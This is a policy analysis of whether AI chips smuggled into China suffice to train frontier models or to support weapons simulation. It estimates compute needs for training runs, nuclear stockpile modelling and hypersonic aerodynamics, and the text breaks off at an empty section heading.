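# Smuggled AI chips: enough to train frontier models, or only for smaller national-security tasks?

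## The question and the terms it needs

AI chip smuggling is the physical movement of advanced processors to a destination or user restricted by US export controls, without the required licence. Most known smuggling is to China, although the controls also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states. Governments care because the same chips can train and run AI models and simulate physical systems, including weapons.

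Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald considered how many smuggled chips would be too many in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, an October 2023 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They reasoned that a laboratory needed thousands or even tens of thousands of AI chips to develop a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the best performance available at the time), and that China would want several such laboratories if it meant to keep pace with the United States. So they set the tolerable flow at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single laboratory needs. They worried about a model that could help with biological or chemical weapons research, or mount cyberattacks on its own.

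Fist and Grunewald's answer compares a stock with a flow. One laboratory must hold thousands or tens of thousands of chips at the same time, while the ceiling of tens or hundreds applies to what the whole country receives in a year. Chips last for years, so 500 smuggled chips a year could add up to 2,500 in five years, which is one reason to set the ceiling so far below the need. Fist and Grunewald granted that a laboratory could in theory train a frontier model on fewer or older chips, though it would cost more and take longer.

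Their best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, plausibly the low thousands, would reach China in 2023. Smuggling has since exceeded that range. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, puts the total through 2025 at the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with wide uncertainty. It is still unclear what anyone can do with that many chips, or with a small part of them.

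### Chips, operations and H100-equivalents

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and neural networks need much the same arithmetic. Most writing on the export controls uses "GPU" and "AI chip" interchangeably, including *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published in early 2025.

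Computing work is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a job is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is FLOP per second. That speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, peaks at roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. On 64-bit numbers (double precision, or FP64), it reaches at most a few per cent of that rate.

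Smuggled shipments mix several generations of chip, so a count of chips can mislead. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI bases the conversion on 8-bit operations per second. In its table of cases, 400 of the older A100 chips equal 126 H100e, while its figures for shipments made up largely of the newer B200 imply about 2.5 H100e per B200. By this measure, a B200 has about eight times the computing power of an A100.

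The conversion ignores memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. It also ignores double-precision performance, so a total in H100e is a poor guide to how much physics the chips could simulate, though it is a fair guide to how much AI training they could do.

### Training, inference and simulation

Training creates a model. The computer runs through a huge body of data, compares the model's output with the data, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, over and over. Four quantities fix how much a set of chips can do:

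training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in a real run. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The formula also includes time, so a chip count means little without a number of days. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, on a chip called the H800. Two thousand such chips would finish that run in about 58 days. Two hundred would need some 19 months, if the work divided perfectly, and by then the model would be well behind its competitors. The figure also excludes the hundreds of experiments that came before the final run, as CSIS points out, so a laboratory with only enough chips for that run could not have developed V3.

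The chips in a training run all work on one job and must exchange results after each small step before any of them can continue, so a slow link or a failed chip can hold up the rest. The usual kind of training therefore needs a cluster, which is a set of chips linked closely enough to work together in this way. Ten thousand GPUs form a cluster if they are in a single well-wired building, but not if they are spread across a hundred offices and joined by ordinary internet lines.

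Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, is far less demanding than training. One copy of a model fits on one or a few servers, and separate copies don't need to communicate, so an operator can spread them over many sites. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without having to train it. The number of chips needed then depends on the number of users, or of automated tasks running at once. According to the CSIS report, the most likely reason DeepSeek had to halt new sign-ups in early 2025 is that it could train a strong model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted to use it.

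Physical simulation, which is older than both, divides an object or a stretch of air into small cells and calculates, in short time steps, how pressure, heat or motion passes between them. Small rounding errors can grow over many thousands of steps, so these programs usually need double precision. Large simulations also need fast links between processors. Their size depends on the physical problem and the detail the engineers want, not on the size of the latest language model.

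### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022. Its stated grounds, repeated in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), put weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance first, and name supercomputing and AI models as the means to them. These concerns are broader than Fist and Grunewald's focus on frontier models. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia lowered only the interconnect speed, and so could lawfully sell China the A800 and H800, close relatives of the banned A100 and H100. CSIS reports that for about a year these chips were good enough that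 hardly anyone had reason to smuggle on a large scale. That helps explain why the guess for 2023 was low, and why it went out of date so quickly once BIS closed the gap in October 2023, the month the CNAS paper appeared. The same revision extended the licence requirement to many more countries, to catch chips on their way to China through third parties.

Nvidia responded with a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth before Commerce imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and Beijing then began to restrict H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a stronger chip from the same generation as the H100, and on 15 January 2026 BIS put the change into a rule. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for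 chips below two performance limits (Federal Register, 2026). One limit is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 and H200 score about 16,000, while the B200 is far above the limit. Exporters must also ship no more than half as much of a product to China as they ship to US customers, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips.

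The reopening had little effect. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, and by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It never obtained permission to sell China the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

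At the start of December 2026, the US still presumes refusal when reviewing licences to export Blackwell and later chips to China, and reviews H200-class chips case by case. Since 19 November it has also required a licence to supply data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. More restrictions may follow. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three further bills to the annual defence act, which has not yet passed.

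Because the export rules have been reversed so often, whether a chip in China counts as smuggled depends on its model, shipment date and paperwork. An H800 could be exported to China without a licence in the summer of 2023, but needed one by the next summer. Chinese law does not help identify smuggled chips because, as Epoch AI notes, selling export-controlled chips is not an offence inside China.

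### From a number of chips to a working machine

Smuggled chips can form one enormous computer only if four conditions hold: buyers can obtain the chips, one actor can gather enough of them, its engineers can make them work as one machine, and all of this can escape detection. Meeting one condition does not guarantee the next, so a headline figure for smuggled chips does not by itself show that such a computer could be built.

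Most of the public evidence concerns supply. Indictments and journalists' interviews with brokers show that chips leave the legal trade in large numbers, and they support estimates for China as a whole. They show much less about who ends up with the chips. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. If 500 buyers held equal shares of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates, each would have about 1,300, which is useful for many purposes but well short of what a frontier laboratory needed even in 2023. The real distribution is surely less even. A government, unlike a smuggling ring, can also change the distribution after the chips are sold. The CSIS report says it is plausible that Beijing could help steer H800s and H100s already in China towards a new DeepSeek data centre.

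Having chips does not guarantee being able to use them. CSIS endorses an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, which attributes China's shortage of computing power less to a lack of chips than to their being spread across many idle small and medium-sized data centres. In discussing Huawei's chips, CSIS also quotes a Beijing chip investor who said the bottleneck was making them work in a cluster. Owners of smuggled Nvidia hardware have better software, but they still need to find network equipment, electricity and engineers.

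Smuggling is easier to keep secret when fewer chips go missing. The CNAS paper proposed random inspections of exported chips, designed to detect the disappearance of 10,000 or more within six months. That is at least ten times the annual flow that the same paper called tolerable, so a group that wanted only a few hundred chips could probably have avoided detection. Smuggling also tends to be discovered late. Epoch AI observes that detection is easier than interception because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. By then, the chips from those deals may long since have reached their buyers.

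How much discovery matters depends on the actor. A Chinese company caught with smuggled servers may lose its supplier and face US sanctions, but it keeps the servers, since its government has no evident wish to remove them. An armed group on the territory of a hostile state would lose everything. The actors also differ in how many chips they have without smuggling. China has a large stock of chips that it made or bought lawfully, and smuggled chips make up about a third of its total, on Epoch AI's median estimate. For a small state under embargo, smuggled chips might be nearly all it has.

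The date matters as much as the actor, because a fixed number of chips can do more each year but falls further behind the frontier. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI that better algorithms and model designs cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, while the computing resources that go into AI grew 4.6-fold each year. If both rates held for three years, the computing power needed would fall 27-fold and the resources going into AI would grow nearly a hundredfold. A thousand H100e in 2026 could then do what took 27,000 in 2023, which was frontier work at the time, but would be further from the 2026 frontier than a thousand were from the frontier in 2023.

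## How many GPUs a frontier training run needs

Two short formulas turn the size of a model into a number of chips. The first gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce an output, then about twice as much work to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The total is about six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Some models, including DeepSeek's, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction counts in the calculation.

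Solving the earlier equation for the number of chips gives the second formula:

chips needed = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. If it averages 40% of the 16-bit peak for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing a model's training compute by this figure gives the number of H100s that could have trained it in 90 days, even if the developer used other chips.

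| Model | Training compute (FLOP), Epoch AI's estimate | H100s needed for 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 150,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would take under 7,000 H100s. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025, would take about 24 times as many. Grok 4's training run is the largest for which Epoch AI gives a figure.

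These estimates vary a good deal in quality. When a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, as Meta does, the first formula gives a close estimate. For GPT-4, Epoch AI used what is known about the hardware and the length of the run. For many closed models it has only benchmark scores, so it estimates their compute from a curve fitted to the scores of models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

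For GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, the benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the training cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the run at 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would complete 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two to nine times the benchmark figure. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative. A chip count for a closed model could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more, even without any uncertainty about utilisation.

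### From chips to training compute

Running the calculation in the other direction shows what a given stock of chips could train.

| H100e in one cluster | 90 days at 40% (FLOP) | 180 days at 40% (FLOP) | 90 days at 20% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 660,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |

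A thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would supply slightly less compute than DeepSeek-R1's training used. Ten thousand would supply 1.5 times GPT-4's training compute, and a hundred thousand about two-thirds of Grok-3's. The last row uses Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled into China through 2025, which would supply four times Grok 4's training compute. This total is an upper limit on what smuggled chips could do in 90 days, because it assumes that one owner holds them all and has linked them into a single working cluster.

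Doubling either the length of the run or the utilisation halves the number of chips needed. A laboratory could train a GPT-4-sized model on 3,400 H100s in six months. With only 20% utilisation, it would need 13,500 to finish in three months.

Forty per cent of peak speed may be generous for a Chinese laboratory. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for Chinese companies because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and slower links between chips. At 15%, a GPT-4-sized run takes 18,000 chips and a Grok 4-sized run about 430,000. Smuggled H100s don't have the H800's limitations, although a makeshift cluster can lose time in other ways. Developers can also gain speed by training partly in 8-bit arithmetic, and Denain and Wu credited one model from the Chinese company MiniMax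 with a peak speed about 50% higher for this reason.

### What the final run leaves out

Both formulas describe the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, the laboratory tries out ideas on small models and repeats the promising ones at larger scale. Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a long run is such an expensive bet that a laboratory wants to be sure of its algorithm first. Some runs fail, and some finished models are never released.

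Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million, or roughly 7% of its total spending on computing. These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents dated from September and projected the last quarter, and OpenAI spread $1 billion a year of research computing over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two.

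Denain and Wu then checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the training compute of each company's released models, converted it to GPU-hours and then to dollars, and divided the result by the company's disclosed spending.

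| Company and period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share rests largely on a guess about the cost of training one video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have been from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

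The ratio applies to chip-hours, so a laboratory doesn't need ten times as many chips as its final run used. The same chips can run experiments for nine months and the final run for three. If a laboratory trains one model of Grok 4's size in a year, using 160,000 H100s for 90 days, and that run is a tenth of its R&D computing, the whole programme would need about 390,000 H100s running all year. At MiniMax's ratio, the figure is about 175,000.

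Developers also need chips to serve users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. A company with the same split would need between 350,000 and 790,000 H100e in total. SpaceXAI was within that range at the end of 2025, with about 615,000, although some of those chips must have arrived after Grok 4 was finished. It was the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI examined. The median estimates for the others were about 1.0 million H100e for Meta's Superintelligence Labs, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.7 million for OpenAI. A company that owned all the chips smuggled to China through 2025 would have about as much capacity as SpaceXAI and less than two-fifths as much as OpenAI.

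Reinforcement learning makes the final run harder to measure. In this stage, the model attempts many problems and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is inference and uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, each operation takes four times as much chip time as it would at 40%. This hardly mattered until about 2024, because most developers used a hundred times more compute for pre-training, the first pass through the data, than for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reinforcement learning has grown quickly since, so a chip count based only on parameters and tokens is increasingly likely to be too low.

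A company may train a small model on synthetic data written by a larger one. Nobody has settled whether the compute used to train the larger model should count toward the small model's total. The answer is partly a matter of definition, but someone needed chips to train the larger model either way.

### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the run's 2.788 million GPU-hours come to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the same figure for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. DeepSeek's reported numbers are therefore believable for the final run, and there is no need to suppose a larger, hidden one.

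V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, but this figure is misleading if read as the total cost of developing the model. MiniMax spent 25 times as much on R&D computing in a year, and Z.ai spent 39 times as much, and neither was obviously ahead of DeepSeek. If V3's final run took the same share of the development effort as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax, the whole effort used between 12 million and 29 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 2,048 chips running nonstop supplies about 18 million GPU-hours a year. A laboratory might just have been able to develop V3 on that one cluster if it could wait long enough and had no customers or other projects.

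The annual budgets are a better guide to what a company behind the frontier needs. Denain and Wu assumed that a GPU-hour costs between $1.50 and $3. At those prices, MiniMax's $141 million would rent between 5,400 and 10,700 GPUs for a year, and Z.ai's $216 million would rent between 8,200 and 16,400. So a Chinese company somewhat behind the frontier was using on the order of 10,000 GPUs for research in 2025, not counting those used to serve customers. That is about five times the widely cited figure for DeepSeek, but a small fraction of what the leading American companies had.

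### The moving frontier

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four- to sixfold), doubling roughly every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation, which would have put GPT-5 at around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But new post-training methods, which train models to reason, had made it possible to cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match one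 with $200 million of pre-training. Applying the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It argued that compute for reasoning training was growing so fast that it would soon match the rest of the run, and that increasing it further would then require more total compute. In September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

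OpenAI disclosed how many chips it used for Astra but not the total FLOP, so any total is an extrapolation. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chips were from the Grace Blackwell line. Each is worth about 2.5 H100e, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run took 90 to 120 days, without naming a source. At 40% utilisation, that gives 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the total for Grok 4. Lower utilisation could halve this estimate, and extensive use of 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double it. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 to September 2026 gives about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so either Astra is below the trend or these assumptions are too cautious. Huang also spoke of bringing 400,000 GPUs online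 for what comes next. If they are the same type, they equal about a million H100e, 1.5 times the total smuggled into China through 2025.

Because frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory can only partly make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. On a fixed cluster, total compute grows in proportion to training time, so a run started today would gain on the frontier for about seven and a half months and then lose ground. Even at that peak, its compute as a share of the frontier's would be less than 40% higher than after 90 days. If the laboratory also can't adopt new methods during the run, and those methods improve threefold a year, the peak comes after about four and a half months and the gain over a 90-day run is only 7%. A buyer who wants a particular capability and doesn't mind when it arrives can still save chips by waiting.

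### Matching last year's frontier

Better methods reduce the computing power a follower needs, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. The threefold yearly gain that CSIS cites is near the bottom of the range. The reasoning methods behind GPT-5 brought a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training within about a year, though Epoch AI calls that figure rough and dependent on the benchmark. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. This last range is a poor guide to savings in training, because running costs also fall when chips get cheaper or developers make models smaller. A threefold yearly gain seems a reasonable cautious assumption, though the gain can reach tenfold in an exceptional year.

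Matching the frontier a year late takes fewer chips than matching it now. The extrapolation for Astra suggests that OpenAI needed something like 250,000 H100e for three or four months in 2026 to train a frontier model. A run of Grok 4's size would need about 54,000 H100s a year later at the threefold rate, or 16,000 at the tenfold rate, again for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

Grok 4 may be the wrong yardstick, however. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Using the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 instead lowers the two figures to 16,000 and 4,800 H100s. The final run for a model at last year's frontier therefore takes between about 5,000 and 54,000 H100s, at most about a fifth of the perhaps 250,000 used for this year's leading model.

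Matching an older model takes far fewer GPUs as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, the 6,800 H100s needed for GPT-4 would fall to about 250 after three years. The real number is probably higher, because some inventions save much more in large runs than in small ones. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the Transformer, the design underlying nearly all language models, as an example. In 2026, a buyer who needs only GPT-4's level of performance could download an open-weight model instead of training one.

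A follower can also train on answers collected from the leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude, and says that MiniMax alone extracted over 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI's essay concludes, from evidence it describes as patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the gap in compute between the leading American companies and many of their Chinese competitors. Methods that poorer laboratories invent also soon help the richer ones. Even a follower that learned every secret of a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months.

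The argument against catching up is weaker for narrow skills. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 97.3% for R1, and 72.6% on AIME, a harder mathematics examination, compared with 79.8%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 28.9% on AIME. Distillation reduced the pre-training needed by several orders of magnitude when measured on MATH alone, but only several-fold when measured on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A group that wants one well-defined skill may therefore need far fewer chips than one that wants a good general-purpose model, but how many fewer depends on the skill.

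## How many GPUs weapons modelling and military AI need

A military may need anything from one graphics card to tens of thousands of H100s, depending on the task. The compute used to train frontier general-purpose models grows fivefold a year, but the requirements for most weapons work don't rise with it. The physics of explosions and airflow doesn't change, and a drone's camera doesn't need a larger model each time OpenAI releases one.

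### Why physical simulation needs double precision

A simulation adds up many tiny changes. Suppose the pressure in one cell is 1,000 units and rises by 0.00001 in each time step. After a million steps it should have risen by 10. A computer that uses 32-bit numbers keeps about seven significant digits, so it rounds 1,000.00001 to 1,000 every time, and after a million steps the pressure is still 1,000. Double precision keeps about 16 digits and gets the right answer.

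Neural networks can tolerate less precise arithmetic. Each training step is already noisy because it uses only a small sample of the data, and later steps correct earlier errors. Chip designers have therefore moved AI work from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits, roughly doubling the speed each time.

Some physics programs can solve a problem roughly in low precision and then refine the answer in double precision. El Capitan, the American nuclear-weapons supercomputer, runs 9.2 times as fast on a benchmark for this method as on the standard one, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The method works best on large sets of linear equations, which are only part of most simulations.

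### Nuclear stockpile computers, from ASCI Red to El Capitan

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and three years later began a programme to maintain its warheads without testing, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*. Intel built the programme's first major supercomputer, ASCI Red, for Sandia National Laboratories. In 1996 it became the first computer to sustain a teraflop, or a trillion double-precision operations a second, and upgrades raised its speed to about 2.4 teraflops by 1999. Its successor, El Capitan, is used for work on the ageing of existing warheads and on two under development, the W87-1 and W93, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024).

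The usual speed test for such machines is Linpack, which solves a huge set of linear equations in double precision. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers, lists El Capitan's Linpack speed as 1,809 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops), about 1.7 million times ASCI Red's speed in 1996.

An H100 has a peak double-precision speed of about 34 teraflops, as Wccftech reports, or about twice that when it uses special circuits for multiplying matrices. Measured speed is a better basis for comparison. Eagle, a Microsoft machine with 14,400 H100s, reaches 561 petaflops on the Linpack benchmark, or 39 teraflops per chip. Dividing another machine's Linpack speed by 39 teraflops gives the number of H100s that would match it.

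| Machine | Linpack speed | H100s for the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1996 | 1.07 teraflops | 1 (36 times as fast) |
| 500th in the world, November 2026 | 2.86 petaflops | 73 |
| 100th in the world, November 2026 | 22.7 petaflops | 580 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 petaflops | 46,000 |
| LineShine, China | 2,198 petaflops | 56,000 |

The speeds of the two lower-ranked machines come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. The result for El Capitan is plausible because the machine has 44,544 AMD accelerators of a similar generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer*.

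Linpack overstates how fast all these computers would run many real simulations. El Capitan delivers 64% of its theoretical peak of 2,821 petaflops on Linpack. On HPCG, a benchmark whose calculations are more like those in many real simulations, it delivers 17.4 petaflops, or 0.6% of its peak. Processors running HPCG spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or other processors. Japan's Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's Linpack speed but 92% of its HPCG speed, because it has fast memory for its size. A real weapons code probably runs at a speed somewhere between the two benchmark results, so the H100 counts in the table could be several times too high or too low.

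Computers have become vastly faster since ASCI Red, but the level of detail they can simulate has grown much less. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation gives eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. At that rate, a computer 1.7 million times as fast can use cells only about 36 times finer. Scientists also use the extra speed to model the physics better and to repeat runs with slightly different assumptions. So no particular number of GPUs marks the point at which a country can simulate a nuclear weapon.

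One H100 is more powerful than the computer the United States started with after it stopped testing nuclear weapons, so a lack of computing power has long since stopped holding most states back. American scientists could check their programs against records of more than a thousand nuclear tests. China conducted 45 tests, and most countries have conducted none. Without such records, a state can use more GPUs to run more detailed simulations, but it can't verify the results.

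China can also build a top supercomputer without smuggled GPUs. LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the fastest machine on the TOP500 list and uses only Chinese-designed general-purpose processors, with no GPUs. It is weaker at low-precision arithmetic, running less than half as fast as El Capitan on the mixed-precision benchmark. China's own chips are therefore strongest at the high-precision arithmetic that weapons physics needs, and smuggled chips help China more with AI.

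Chinese weapons institutes still look abroad for technology. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that units that simulate nuclear explosions were among those seeking Nvidia chips. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes continued purchases at another national centre. Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) reports that the American company Cadence admitted in a 2025 plea agreement that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university. The US believes the university builds supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions. Chip-design technology helps a country design its own processors, which may be more valuable to a weapons programme than a shipment of GPUs.

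### Hypersonic aerodynamics

A vehicle flying at more than five times the speed of sound heats the air around it until molecules break apart and react. A simulation has to calculate the airflow, this chemistry and the heating of the vehicle's surface. Simulation is valuable because wind tunnels reproduce such conditions only briefly and usually on small models.

The computing power required to simulate a flow depends mostly on how engineers handle turbulence. If they replace the small eddies with an average, a modest cluster can work through many combinations of speed and angle. Calculating every eddy can occupy one of the world's largest computers for a single case. Design work mostly uses averages, and separate cases can run on separate machines.

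China does not publish how much computing its hypersonic programme uses. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that a military aerodynamics centre was simulating hypersonic vehicles on a supercomputer with processors from Phytium, a Chinese designer. A smaller example comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. In April 2026 one of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing services with at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). In double precision, 24 A100s equal about seven H100s. The work may not have been on hypersonic flight, but the purchase gives an idea of how much computing one engineering group rents.

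### The B300's missing double precision

Nvidia sharply reduced double-precision performance on the B300, the successor to the B200. Nvidia's specification lists 100 teraflops for a rack of 72 B300s, or 1.39 teraflops per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives the same per-chip figure, compared with 40 teraflops for the B200. The cut is large enough that a chip's value for AI no longer indicates its value for physics.

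| Chip | Peak FP64 speed (teraflops) | H100e for AI | FP64 teraflops per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 31 |
| H100 | 34 | 1 | 34 |
| B200 | 40 | 2.5 | 16 |
| B300 | 1.39 | about 2.5 | 0.6 |

A shipment of 1,000 B300s adds about 2,500 H100 equivalents to an estimate of smuggled computing power, but its peak double-precision performance equals that of only 41 H100s, so 150 older A100s would be more useful to a weapons laboratory.

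The difference is smaller for programs limited by memory, which may do only two operations for every 12 bytes they fetch. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, gives the B300 a memory speed of up to 8 trillion bytes a second. That is enough to supply about 1.3 teraflops of this work, almost exactly the chip's limit. An H100 has less than half the memory speed, so a B300 should keep up with it on HPCG-like calculations despite its reduced arithmetic speed. The B300 is a poor choice for programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch.

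Programmers can also imitate double precision by combining many low-precision operations. But the best-known technique uses 8-bit integers, and Nvidia cut the B300's speed on those to about a fourteenth of the B200's. HSSL's *NVIDIA reaffirms commitment to FP64 as future GPUs target stronger HPC performance* quotes a company representative who says that Nvidia wants to restore some double-precision capability in later generations.

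### Recognition, guidance, signals and planning

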